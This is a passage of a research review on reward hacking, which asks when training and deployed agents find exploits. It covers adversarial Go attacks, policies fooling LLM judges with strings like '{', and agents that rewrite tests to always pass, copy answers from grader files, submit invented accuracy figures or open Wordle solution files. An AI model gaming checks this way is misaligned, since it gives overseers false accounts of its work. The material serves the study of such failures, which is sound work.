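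The winning strategy was rare in KataGo's training but broad and fairly simple to carry out, so it is a clear counterexample to the assumption that an exploit missed in training must be narrow. A strong Go player among the researchers learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against, which would not happen if the strategy were an exact sequence of moves.

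Search made KataGo lose less often, but it didn't prevent the losses even at 10 million positions per move. KataGo's search uses its network to choose which moves to examine and to judge who is ahead, so the network's mistakes about rings of stones also affect the search. A direct optimizer built on a flawed network is therefore a weaker check than a search that can verify its results, as in a short chess puzzle.

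KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the trap was under way. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily, and it won none of 50 games against one of the later networks at a low search setting. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, adding about half as much training as it had already received. The adversary then won 47% of games when the newer KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and 17.5% when it examined 100,000. The adversary still captured a ring of stones, but in a slightly different way.

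In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), the researchers fine-tuned an adversary that won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. KataGo's developer then added positions from the adversary's games to KataGo's training. Another round of fine-tuning produced an adversary that won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The lower win rates suggest that each defence made the weakness harder to exploit. But the original adversary's failure against a defended KataGo was a poor predictor of what further training would find, because the weakness remained and the adversary only had to learn a new way to exploit it.

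## Training runs with known loopholes: which exploits are found, and when

Researchers found KataGo's blind spot by training an adversary. When they know a loophole in advance, they can count how often a policy uses it at each training step. Runs with known loopholes test the third premise of the smoothness argument, that training ends before the network has learned the exploits. In these runs, the first exploit a policy learned was usually the one that earned rewards most often at the start of training. Training missed exploits that the starting policy almost never produced, but it also missed good strategies for the same reason.

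Nearly all of these runs used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the others.

### Judges that accept empty answers

When no simple rule can check an answer, developers often have a second language model, called a judge, compare it with a reference answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed while using a judge with 72 billion parameters. The policy found an exploit that nobody had planted. Its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them correct.

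Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained policies against two small judges, one of which they had made by fine-tuning the other to grade mathematics. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers, but after about 450 training iterations, a policy with 7 billion parameters began to exploit it, mostly by answering with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. A policy trained against the original judge did not do this, even though that judge accepted 24% of the test answers that consisted of empty symbols, compared with 30% for the fine-tuned judge. Huang and colleagues suspected that their policies were too weak to exploit the original judge.

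Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a simpler account. Training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiply the two rates:

exposure = N × p × a

Here N is the number of answers per training step, p is the probability that the policy produces the exploit in a given answer, and a is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. If the policy writes 256 answers per step, 2% of them are "{", and the judge accepts "{" on 60% of problems, the exposure is about 3 rewarded exploits per step.

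The exact wording of an exploit can matter a lot. Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned judge accepted the string "{" on 63% of problems, while the original judge accepted it on 13%. The difference between the judges was much smaller when averaged over all empty symbols. When they trained the same starting policies against both judges on hard problems, exploits took hold in all three runs with the fine-tuned judge and in one of three with the original.

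### Seeding exploits at different doses

The exploits that a policy often produces might also be the ones that a judge accepts, and ordinary runs could not then separate the effects of propensity and acceptance. Lyu and colleagues therefore set the propensity themselves. They collected 14 kinds of exploit, including "{", the single word "True", a fake system notice and a claim that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer. To measure acceptance, they had each judge grade each exploit on 471 mathematics problems.

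The researchers then fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with exploits. They made three versions of the policy. Each exploit made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third, in an order that differed between exploits. The judges stayed the same, so making an exploit more common did not make it more acceptable to the judges. Before reward training, the researchers sampled 4,000 answers from each version on each set of problems to measure how often it actually used each exploit.

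The 36 main runs had three parts:

- 24 runs combined four judges, the three versions of the policy, and either easy or hard problems.
- 9 runs tested three further judges on hard problems.
- 3 control runs used a policy fine-tuned without any exploits, against the most vulnerable judge.

Each run lasted 300 steps, with 256 answers per step. Every ten steps, the researchers measured the share of evaluation answers that used a given exploit, were wrong, and fooled the judge. An exploit's onset was the first of two consecutive evaluations at which this share was at least five percentage points above its starting value.

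Exploits took hold in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold had the highest exposure. It had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs and the highest propensity in two, and in five it had neither. No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. Among the seeded runs on hard problems, an exploit took hold in 12 of the 13 runs that had one at or above that level, and in none of the other eight.

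These 12 runs started from only three versions of the policy, so they are not 12 independent tests. Lyu and colleagues then made six new starting policies, each seeded with just two exploits that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose pairs in which the exploit with the higher exposure had either the lower acceptance or the lower propensity, and recorded their predictions before training. The first run for each pair went as follows:

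| Pair | Exploit | Propensity | Acceptance | Exposure | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirmed the answer | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Step 60 |
| A | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | None |
| B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Step 40 |
| B | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | Step 50 |
| C | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Step 60 |
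| C | Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | None |

In all six runs, the exploit with the higher exposure appeared first, and onset fell within the predicted range of steps. This is strong evidence that the product of the two rates is a better predictor than either rate alone, at least for this policy.

In the main runs, the time to onset was also roughly inversely proportional to exposure, which agrees with the theoretical escape time for a rare action under the plain gradient. By onset, each exploit had produced between 234 and 804 rewarded answers.

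Seeding tests fairly directly whether low propensity protects a policy. It makes an exploit more common without changing the judge, so the width of the reward peak stays the same. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, exploits took hold in 0 of 112 cases at the lowest dose, 2 of 112 at the middle dose and 7 of 112 at the highest. On its own, this trend just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

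Some of these exploits may also be fairly narrow, since the acceptance rate of the chosen string could differ by up to 67 percentage points from the average for similar strings. But nearly every exploit is a fixed answer that doesn't depend on the problem, so spectral bias gives no reason to expect a network to learn it late.

### Why a rare success counts for more on hard problems

In the runs on easy problems, no exploit took hold, even with an exposure as high as 9.4. The explanation is probably in how GRPO turns rewards into advantages. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets the advantage

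A = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

When the judge accepts one of the eight answers in a group, that answer's advantage is about 2.5. When it accepts six, each accepted answer gets about 0.54. An exploit that is the only accepted answer, on a problem the policy can't otherwise solve, is therefore reinforced nearly five times as strongly as one accepted alongside five correct answers. If the judge accepts all eight, every advantage is zero.

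Three of the first four judges were vulnerable. Early in training, those three accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. Dividing by the standard deviation accounts for only part of this gap, because subtracting the average alone would still make the advantage about twice as large on hard problems.

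Exploits that the judge rejects get a negative advantage, so an exploit gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other answers. Take an exploit that works 60% of the time. If the judge accepts 21% of answers overall, training reinforces the exploit. If it accepts 64% overall, training slowly discourages it, however common it is. The researchers built this comparison into a second score:

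p(a − q₀)/√(q₀(1 − q₀))

Here q₀ is the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, an exploit that took hold had a higher score than one that didn't in 99.3% of comparisons. It had higher exposure in 97.4% and higher acceptance in 93.7%, so acceptance alone is still a useful warning.

The easy and hard problems came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. If it explains most of the contrast, a lone exploit earns the most on problems the model often fails, which are the ones developers need to train it on to improve it.

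### Blocking and replacing exploits

Starting exposure predicts only the first exploit. In three of the four runs with pairs A and B, the second exploit took hold 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. The second exploits had starting exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46, lower than any exploit had needed in the main runs.

In every run where one exploit later replaced another as the dominant one, the judge accepted the new exploit more often. Once most answers in each group use "{", the group's average acceptance approaches 69%, the rate at which the judge accepts "{", so further uses of it gain little. "Thought process:", which the judge accepts 86% of the time, still scores above average. But a better exploit can take over only if the policy is still producing it by then. In the fourth run, the policy had stopped producing the exploit with the higher acceptance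 rate, and the first exploit remained dominant.

Training can thus favour a common but unreliable exploit early on and a more reliable one later. A list of the exploits in a policy's answers after 50 steps would be a poor guide to its behaviour after 300.

Blocking one known exploit also did not stop others from taking hold. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs, each with a rule that rejected one exploit. In two runs they blocked the exploit that had originally taken hold first, and another took hold only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had. In the other two they blocked the exploit that the judge accepted most often, and the same exploit as before took hold first. Predictions based on exposure were correct about the first exploit in three of the four runs, while those based on acceptance alone were correct in none.

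### How long an unseeded policy might take

Without seeding, these exploits were very rare. Only 19 of 174,760 answers sampled from the original model resembled any of the 14. Even if all 19 were the same exploit and the judge accepted every one, the exposure would be

256 × 19/174,760 ≈ 0.028

rewarded exploits per step, or about one every 36 steps. This is about 70 times lower than the lowest exposure at which an exploit took hold in the main runs. None of the three control runs showed exploitation within 300 steps. In a further unseeded run, against the fine-tuned judge that Huang and colleagues had found so exploitable, the policy produced only 5 exploit-like answers out of 76,800.

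If onset still required 234 to 804 rewarded answers, it would come very roughly 8,000 to 29,000 steps into training. The researchers' timing formula, ln t = 5.64 − 1.03 ln(exposure), gives about 11,000 steps. Both estimates are extrapolations far beyond the 300 steps observed.

Both figures depend on several assumptions. The first range assumes that the exploit keeps earning rewards at its starting rate, but the rate grows as training reinforces the exploit, so onset would come earlier. Both figures assume that the 19 answers all used the same exploit and that it always works. If either assumption is wrong, onset would come later. Both also assume that a reward every 36 steps has the same cumulative effect as several rewards per step, but the updates in between might undo each reward's effect. The policy might also become good enough at the problems that the exploit no longer scores above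 average.

The earlier runs suggest that unseeded exploitation doesn't always take thousands of steps. The policy that Huang and colleagues trained needed only about 450 iterations, though it was a larger model in a different setup, so the two step counts aren't directly comparable. For the small model, the control runs support the third premise over 300 steps, but they provide little evidence that it would hold in a run 100 times as long.

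### Predicting onset across training recipes

Exposure was a good predictor when exploits competed within one run, but comparing different runs is harder. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs with 33 combinations of model and training settings, called recipes. The models had 0.6 billion or 4 billion parameters and solved programming problems under one of two loopholes. In 305 runs, the model could write its own version of the function that tested its code. In the other 20, it could earn full reward by hard-coding the answers to the examples shown in the prompt. *SimHack* defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are exploits, a much higher threshold than a rise of five percentage points.

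Policies with a higher initial rate of exploits did not always reach onset sooner. Identical starting policies could reach it at very different times, depending on the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of answers sampled per problem. Sampling more answers tended to make onset earlier, which is expected if the main obstacle is producing the first successful exploits.

Starting with easy problems also led to earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when exploits compete with few correct answers. This fits the role of difficulty in the experiments with judges.

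These findings are compatible with exposure's success as a predictor, because Lyu and colleagues asked which of several exploits would come first with the same policy, judge, problems and learning rate, while Deng and colleagues compared runs in which those conditions differed. Exposure has the same limit when conditions change, since a value of 1.92 could be enough on hard problems and 9.4 was too little on easy ones. The initial rates in the programming runs also count attempts to weaken the tests even when those attempts didn't earn full reward, so they are closer to propensity than to exposure.

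To predict when exploitation begins, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks the probabilities that the policy solves each problem, exploits it or does neither. At each simulated step, it draws some answers at random and updates the probabilities. It also updates those for other problems, because reinforcing an exploit on one problem can make it more likely on others. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict runs of the larger one under eight recipes.

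The median predicted onset was off by 11% on average. When the researchers used five real runs of each recipe to predict the other five, the error was 24%, which shows how much onset varies by chance. Both errors were zero for one recipe with a lower learning rate, probably because no run reached onset. Without that recipe, the averages are about 13% and 27%. The researchers also used the simulator to choose four new problem orders. Real training runs with these orders reached onset 97% later on average than runs with four standard orders. A delay that large from reordering the same problems is hard to attribute to the network's smoothness.

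The exploits that spread did not always start out as the most common mistakes. With the hard-coding loophole, wrong programs that happened to pass the visible examples were fairly common at first and plain hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding dominated by the end.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the researchers planted weaknesses in the judge but not the policy. The judge gave a bonus for a chosen feature, such as certain words, self-praise or a strict format. Exploitation took hold in six of eight settings, between steps 68 and 478. The researchers think the features in the other two were too rare for the policy to discover in the time available.

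Exploits tended to take hold earlier when the feature appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. On an instruction-following task, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers and took hold at step 116. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers and took hold at step 478. This is probably because rewarding good answers also reinforces whatever else they contain, so an exploit can become more common before the bonus for it has much effect. The pattern is tentative because it is based on only six onsets.

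The strict format is the closest of these exploits to a narrow target. When the researchers directly asked the model for each feature, it produced the format correctly in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the others. The format also spread more slowly after onset. The model's imprecision seems to delay such an exploit, as the smoothness argument predicts, but the model still learned it by step 301.

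### A few bad examples before reward training

Researchers deliberately taught the seeded policies their exploits, but a policy can also learn exploits by accident. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in two files, one for the solution and one for the test. The model could solve the puzzle, change its target number, or rewrite the test to always pass. Without further preparation, two of eight models learned to exploit the setup during reward training.

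The researchers then fine-tuned the models on every solution by OpenAI's o4-mini that passed the test, about 15,600 in total. About 1.2% of these passed because o4-mini had cheated without being told to. After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. Reward training then sharply raised the cheating rate in some models within 100 steps. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, eventually cheated in more than 96% of evaluation answers. When the researchers repeated the training of the 7-billion-parameter model without the cheating examples, its cheating rate stayed near zero.

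In a separate test, three smaller models were fine-tuned on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. Exploitation rose most slowly in all three models when the share was 5%. Propensity again affects timing, but it doesn't explain all the differences between models. One 8-billion-parameter Llama model almost never cheated, even after fine-tuning on data that included exploits.

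The examples also influenced which exploit the models used. The 7-billion-parameter model almost always rewrote the test. A 3-billion-parameter model that had seen no examples changed the target number instead. Both models could use either exploit, so the difference is hard to explain by the shape of the reward alone. Khalifa and colleagues also found some transfer of exploits to other programming tasks.

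In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model in programming environments that Anthropic uses for its own models. Before reward training, they told the model about the exploits, either by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents or by describing them in its prompt. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about what happens once a model knows an exploit, but little about whether the model would have discovered one unaided.

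### An exploit that fails, fades and returns

A high propensity to exploit a loophole is not enough if the first attempts fail. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on LeetCode programming problems. The models could overwrite the function that tested their code, but the prompt didn't suggest this. Training went through the same three phases with all five random seeds.

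For about the first 10 steps, the models rewrote the test function in many answers, but the new tests still checked the program's results, and the models' own programs failed them. From then until about step 25, the models rewrote the tests less often and mostly tried to solve the problems. They then returned to rewriting the tests, but replaced the checks with statements that only printed text, so no program could fail. This version soon dominated, and in the final evaluation the models used it on 99.9% and 78.9% of problems.

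The models often tried the first version of the exploit, but each attempt had a very low chance of reward. Wu and Tang think the honest attempts in the middle phase taught the models what kind of output would pass, which led to the better exploit. Alternatively, a few answers might have contained the print-only version from the start, and training could have amplified them without the models learning what would pass. Knowing how often each version appeared in the early training steps would help to separate the two explanations.

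Whether and when the models returned to the exploit depended on how much reward they could earn by solving the problems. When the problems were easier, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them and never went back to the exploit, but the weaker model still did. The researchers also limited the number of correct answers per step that could influence training. As they lowered this limit from 50 to 10, both models returned to the exploit sooner. This is better evidence for the role of difficulty than a comparison of easy and hard problems, because the problems stayed the same.

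A developer who checked only the middle phase would have seen exploitation falling and might have concluded that training was removing it.

### Limits of planted loopholes

The trained policies in these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading models have. A larger model may be more prone to exploiting graders because it may know much more about their weaknesses, but its developers may also have trained it to avoid exploits. The experiments don't show which effect is larger, and the differences between models in *Countdown-Code* are a reason not to extrapolate from size alone.

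The count also misses any exploits outside the 14 kinds that Lyu and colleagues wrote detectors for, and they note that larger policies may find others. One judge's weaknesses are also a poor guide to another's. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a judge released in 2026, accepted "{" on 84.7% of the test problems and almost none of the other exploits. Qwen3.8-27B, released the same year, accepted each of the 14 on at most 1.5% of problems.

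The largest gap in these experiments, as a test of the smoothness argument, is that nearly all the exploits were short and easy to carry out, and most worked on many tasks. No experiment planted an exploit that needed a long, exact sequence of actions, like the Atari twitches that overflow a memory buffer, and training might well miss one. These runs show that training finds simple exploits once they earn enough reward, but they largely don't test the argument's first premise, about how narrow the feared strategies are.

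### When training misses the good strategy

A policy can also fail to learn the behaviour its designers want because it is unlikely to try it. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to move around small maps written as text. In one, called Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps and earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The agents learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. Çağatan and Zhao report that the agents never tried completing laps.

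The agents may not have lost much reward by not completing laps. They earned about 22 points by stepping back and forth, while a much larger model that completed laps without any training on the task earned about 24, well below the researchers' estimated maximum of about 50. The gap was much larger on the hidden score, which measures the progress around the track that the designers wanted but was not used in training. The trained agents ended near 0, and the larger model scored about 48.

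A clearer case is Island Navigation, where the reward matches the designers' goal, with no loophole. The agent has to reach a target without stepping into water. It loses a point with every step, and entering the water ends the episode. The smaller models learned to walk straight into the water because this lost fewer points than wandering without finding the target. Reaching the target would have earned far more. One 14-billion-parameter run learned to reach it, but others at the same size did not.

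Several standard remedies failed. In a map where a shortcut is penalized only while a supervisor is present, a prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the unsafe strategy but did not prevent it. Giving credit for individual steps instead of whole episodes didn't help there or in Island Navigation. A small bonus for randomness changed little on any of the maps where training had failed, and a larger one made the models' output incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao think the models' early competence caused these failures, because the models head for the nearest reward before trying anything else.

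## Tests of finished agents: simple exploits and exploits found during the task

Training runs with short, easy loopholes barely test the smoothness argument's first premise, that the feared exploits are narrow and rare. Tests of finished agents, which are trained models with fixed weights that can run commands, read files and try again, are more informative. In these tests, exploits often take less work than the task itself. Agents also find exploits while they work, which undermines an assumption behind the argument's conclusion, that a policy can use an exploit only if training has stored it in the network.

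### Shortcuts that take less work than the task

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on realistic six-step tasks in four areas: processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and rebuilding datasets from fragments. The agents had a command line, Python and 15 minutes per task, and their instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring. A grader outside the agents' environment recomputed the correct answers, and separate rule-based checks searched the activity logs for six kinds of exploit. A run with a correct answer could therefore still count as an exploit.

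One task asked the agent to find the ID numbers that met certain conditions in a 50-megabyte log. Solving it honestly takes about eight tool calls (single commands or file operations). OpenAI's o3 listed the task folder, found an index file meant for the grader, and copied the answers out of it in two calls. On another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and saw that the script never opened the machine-learning model the agent was supposed to train. It then submitted invented accuracy figures and an empty model file. Many other plausible figures would have passed the same check, so this exploit wasn't narrow.

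Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero. Thaman argues that reward hacking appears when the exploit is simpler than the honest solution, given how the agent searches. To test this, Thaman made a harder version of each step, with more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks but the same shortcuts. The median number of tool calls in successful honest runs rose from 12 to 23, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models.

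A longer run also gives an agent more chances to come across a shortcut, which could raise the rate even if the agent were no more tempted by it. As a rough check, suppose that each tool call carries a fixed chance of starting an exploit. Going from 12 calls to 23 would then raise the rates as follows:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks | Harder tasks, if the chance per call were fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
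| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

The extra calls alone could explain the whole increase for the models that exploited most. Thaman's explanation fits better for the models that rarely exploited the standard tasks, because their rates rose by more than the extra calls would predict. But those low rates are based on very few exploits, and Thaman warns that the increases for individual models with rates near zero aren't statistically significant. The harder tasks also contained more decoy files, which Thaman elsewhere lists as something an agent might exploit, so the shortcuts may not have stayed exactly the same.

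Exploit rates seem to depend on uncertainty about the answer as well as effort. When Thaman chained steps together, exploit rates rose sharply in chains of five. In all four areas, the fifth step is the first one graded on hidden data, so it is the first step where an agent can't check its own work.

The benchmark's closest test of reinforcement learning was its comparison of DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero. Both started from the same base model, which DeepSeek then trained mainly on example answers to make V3 and directly by reinforcement learning to make R1-Zero. V3 used exploits 0.6% of the time (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%), with a gap of at least 11 percentage points in every area. R1-Zero's much higher rate on new tasks would be surprising if reinforcement learning tended to leave exploits undiscovered.

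The comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because, as Thaman acknowledges, the two models' later training differed in other ways. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, treats any finding from a single model family as specific to that family, which is a sensible way to read this one. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always produce a high exploit rate. The two Claude 4.5 models were trained with it, but they never exploited the standard tasks and solved about as many of them as o3 did.

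Large programming projects offer shortcuts even when researchers haven't planted any. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents write 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features but not the hidden tests, which combined those features. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates was wider for weaker models and for larger projects. The widest gap was 21 percentage points for projects under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points for those over 25,000 lines.

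Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad because a program can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones through ordinary mistakes, as Khalifa and colleagues point out in their work on programming exploits. But some cases were deliberate. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. Although the program was long, the rule for writing it was much simpler than a real compiler.

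### Exploits that are hard to carry out

Some exploits are harder to produce, such as the strict format in the rubric experiments by Wang and colleagues. It required roughly an answer with exactly three labelled parts, which their small model often got wrong, and it spread slowly in training. The researchers repeated that training run with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 for using the format. A larger bonus moved the onset from step 316 to step 262, but with all three bonuses the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% of high-scoring answers to 30%. In a set of medical questions, an exploit that used favoured words went from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps. This comparison is inexact because the tasks differed and the researchers smoothed the format data more heavily. But the format didn't spread faster with more reward, which suggests that the model's limited ability to produce it was holding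 it back.

This protection depends on the model's ability. Wang and colleagues trained only one policy, with 4 billion parameters. A leading model would probably produce three labelled parts almost every time, so the same exploit would be easy for it. Slow spread also didn't prevent damage. On a separate instruction-following test, the models trained with the format bonus and the favoured-words bonus both scored 27.3%, while a model trained with no bonus scored 33.3%.

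Greater ability makes both exploits and honest solutions easier, so its overall effect on exploitation isn't obvious. In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps, but in Thaman's benchmark, o3 had the second-highest task success rate and the second-highest exploit rate.

### A general habit or a specific trick

If a policy learns an exploit on one kind of task, a bias towards smooth functions should make it behave similarly on similar tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested this with models that had learned to cheat on the arithmetic puzzles of Countdown-Code. They gave the models short programming problems from HumanEval, a standard benchmark, with up to three tests visible. Among the solutions that passed the visible tests, they measured the share that were cheats, using another language model as the judge. Its verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with human ones.

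For two models with 7 billion parameters, the share rose from 3% and 4% before any of this training to 38% and 41% afterwards. For a third model, with 8 billion parameters, it rose from 3% after fine-tuning on examples to 17% after reward training. On harder problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, the three models ended at 10% to 14%.

On the puzzles, the fine-tuned models had learned to overwrite the test so that it always passed, but on HumanEval they wrote the expected answers into their programs. When asked for a function that returns the largest divisor of n other than n itself, one model wrote a function that always returned 1, which was correct for both visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models generalized a disposition to exploit proxy rewards rather than any specific technique.

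The change of technique is good evidence against a purely memorized trick. It is unclear how broad the disposition is, because the new problems closely resembled the old ones. Each had a solution file and a test file, and the prompt stated that only passing the test would count. The original models also cheated occasionally on HumanEval, so training may have strengthened an existing tendency. A disposition to pass a check by any means whenever the prompt shows one would explain the results, even if it did not extend to very different tasks.

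In another experiment, the researchers added a few sentences to the training prompts saying that the test had a loophole and how to use it. The models then cheated nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed those sentences, the same models almost never cheated. Smoothness therefore doesn't guarantee that an exploit will spread to similar tasks, since a policy can learn to use the exploit or not based on a small part of its input. Whether it spreads seems to depend on which features of the training prompts were correlated with the reward.

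Penalizing cheating during training on the puzzles also reduced cheating on coding problems. In experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, the cheating rate of one 7-billion-parameter model fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode.

### Learning an exploit without training

An agent may not need to have learned a particular exploit. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave language models text versions of games such as Wordle, in which the player has a few guesses to find a secret five-letter word. The models also had access to files where the researchers had planted exploits. Some games had a file containing the solution, while others had available source code with a bug in it. The Wordle bug filled out any guess shorter than five letters with letters from the secret word.

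In one experiment, each model played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier ones. The researchers ran this 20 times per model. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before first opening the solution file, then almost always opened it again in later games. Two other models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, never opened it. No training took place between games, so the change must have come from what the model remembered, perhaps little more than the file's location.

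Memory can turn a rare discovery into a common behaviour. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of finding an exploit in each game and always reuses it afterwards. The share of games it exploits would rise from 5% in the first game to 40% by the tenth, and average 24% over all ten. A test that starts every game afresh would show only the 5% rate.

Wordle also shows why an exploit doesn't have to be stored in the weights. Only one word wins on the first guess, which is about as narrow as an optimum can be. The word changes each game, so training can't teach it to a network in advance. But looking for a solution file and copying the answer is the same procedure every time. In one run with only two guesses allowed, a model read the source code, noticed the bug with short guesses and planned to use it. It then looked through the other files, found the answer and entered it as its first guess.

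### Why a smooth network can still reach a narrow exploit

Spectral bias and the related results about transformers concern a single pass through the network. An agent makes many passes, and the input to each includes the output of earlier passes and the results of tool calls. Suppose one pass can enlarge a small difference in its input by at most a factor of 1.5, which is fairly smooth. Over 40 passes, the difference can grow by a factor of 1.5^40, or about 11 million. This is only an illustration, because text doesn't vary continuously, but it shows how a chain of smooth steps can produce very abrupt behaviour.

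Parity is a more exact example. Transformers struggle to learn it in one pass but learn it well when they write out the steps. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) adds that written steps help even though a transformer can in principle represent parity in one pass. The steps therefore affect what a network can learn in practice as well as what it can express.

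Tools give an agent information that its network never had. A model that reads a password from a file can type it exactly, although it would have almost no chance of guessing it. An agent that searches and retries is partly a direct optimizer in the smoothness argument's terms, even though training produced the network that guides the search.

The agent still has to sample every step that leads to the exploit. Roth and colleagues tested this by making the Wordle solution harder to find over six levels. At the easiest level the prompt gave the file's location, and at the hardest the file was encrypted, with its key in a different folder. Exploit rates fell steadily as the file became harder to reach. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 used the file every time when the prompt gave its location, but never when they had to look for it, because they didn't look. Their result is only weak evidence of how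 they would behave in a longer task that happened to take them past the file.

Limits on time and computation also restrict what an agent can find, though raising them gives it more room for honest work too. In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap between results on visible and hidden tests as agents revised their programs. The gap never disappeared for any agent, and the largest gaps often grew, whereas more revision should have closed the gap if exploits were just unfinished honest attempts. Some revisions probably fixed one visible test at a time without improving the underlying design.

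An agent that has found an exploit may still choose not to use it. In the Wordle games, Gemini 3.1 Pro once worked out the bug with short guesses and rejected it because it broke the rules, but in the same passage it then investigated where the game stored the secret word. Models' choices also varied between exploits. In games with a solution file, GPT-5.4 never opened the file and Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened it in 1.8% of runs. When the exploit was a bug in the game, they used it in 28% and 36% of runs, respectively. Explicitly telling models not to exploit the game lowered the rates, but not to zero.

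Some of these cases may be innocent. The default instructions mentioned the files and didn't forbid opening them, so, as the researchers acknowledge, a model might have read one out of something like curiosity. A weak model could also trigger a bug by accident.

The rates also depend on how easy the exploits were to find. Roth and colleagues planted theirs to be found. Thaman says the other benchmark copied common testing practice and had no planted exploits, but its tasks were designed to offer shortcuts. Both benchmarks therefore measure how readily agents use exploits that are easy to find. They provide much less evidence about obscure exploits, which are the kind the smoothness argument is about.

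Agents have found exploits that nobody placed for them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that could explore a workspace that still contained earlier test results. They listed a folder, opened the saved results, read the expected answer to the current question and gave it word for word. Each step was ordinary, and the agents did the same in other runs. The researchers discovered this because the agents had passed a test case that was impossible to pass honestly.

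*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports a more unusual exploit. Gemini 3.5 Flash was writing programs for a cloud-scheduling task, and the best programs without exploits scored about 0.01. Some of its programs searched the chain of functions running them for the scoring function, then tried to use it to compare candidate solutions and keep the best. Exploits of this kind typically scored above 0.015. In these cases, a trained network had written a program to optimize the proxy reward directly.

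## Case reports from simulators, games and frontier models

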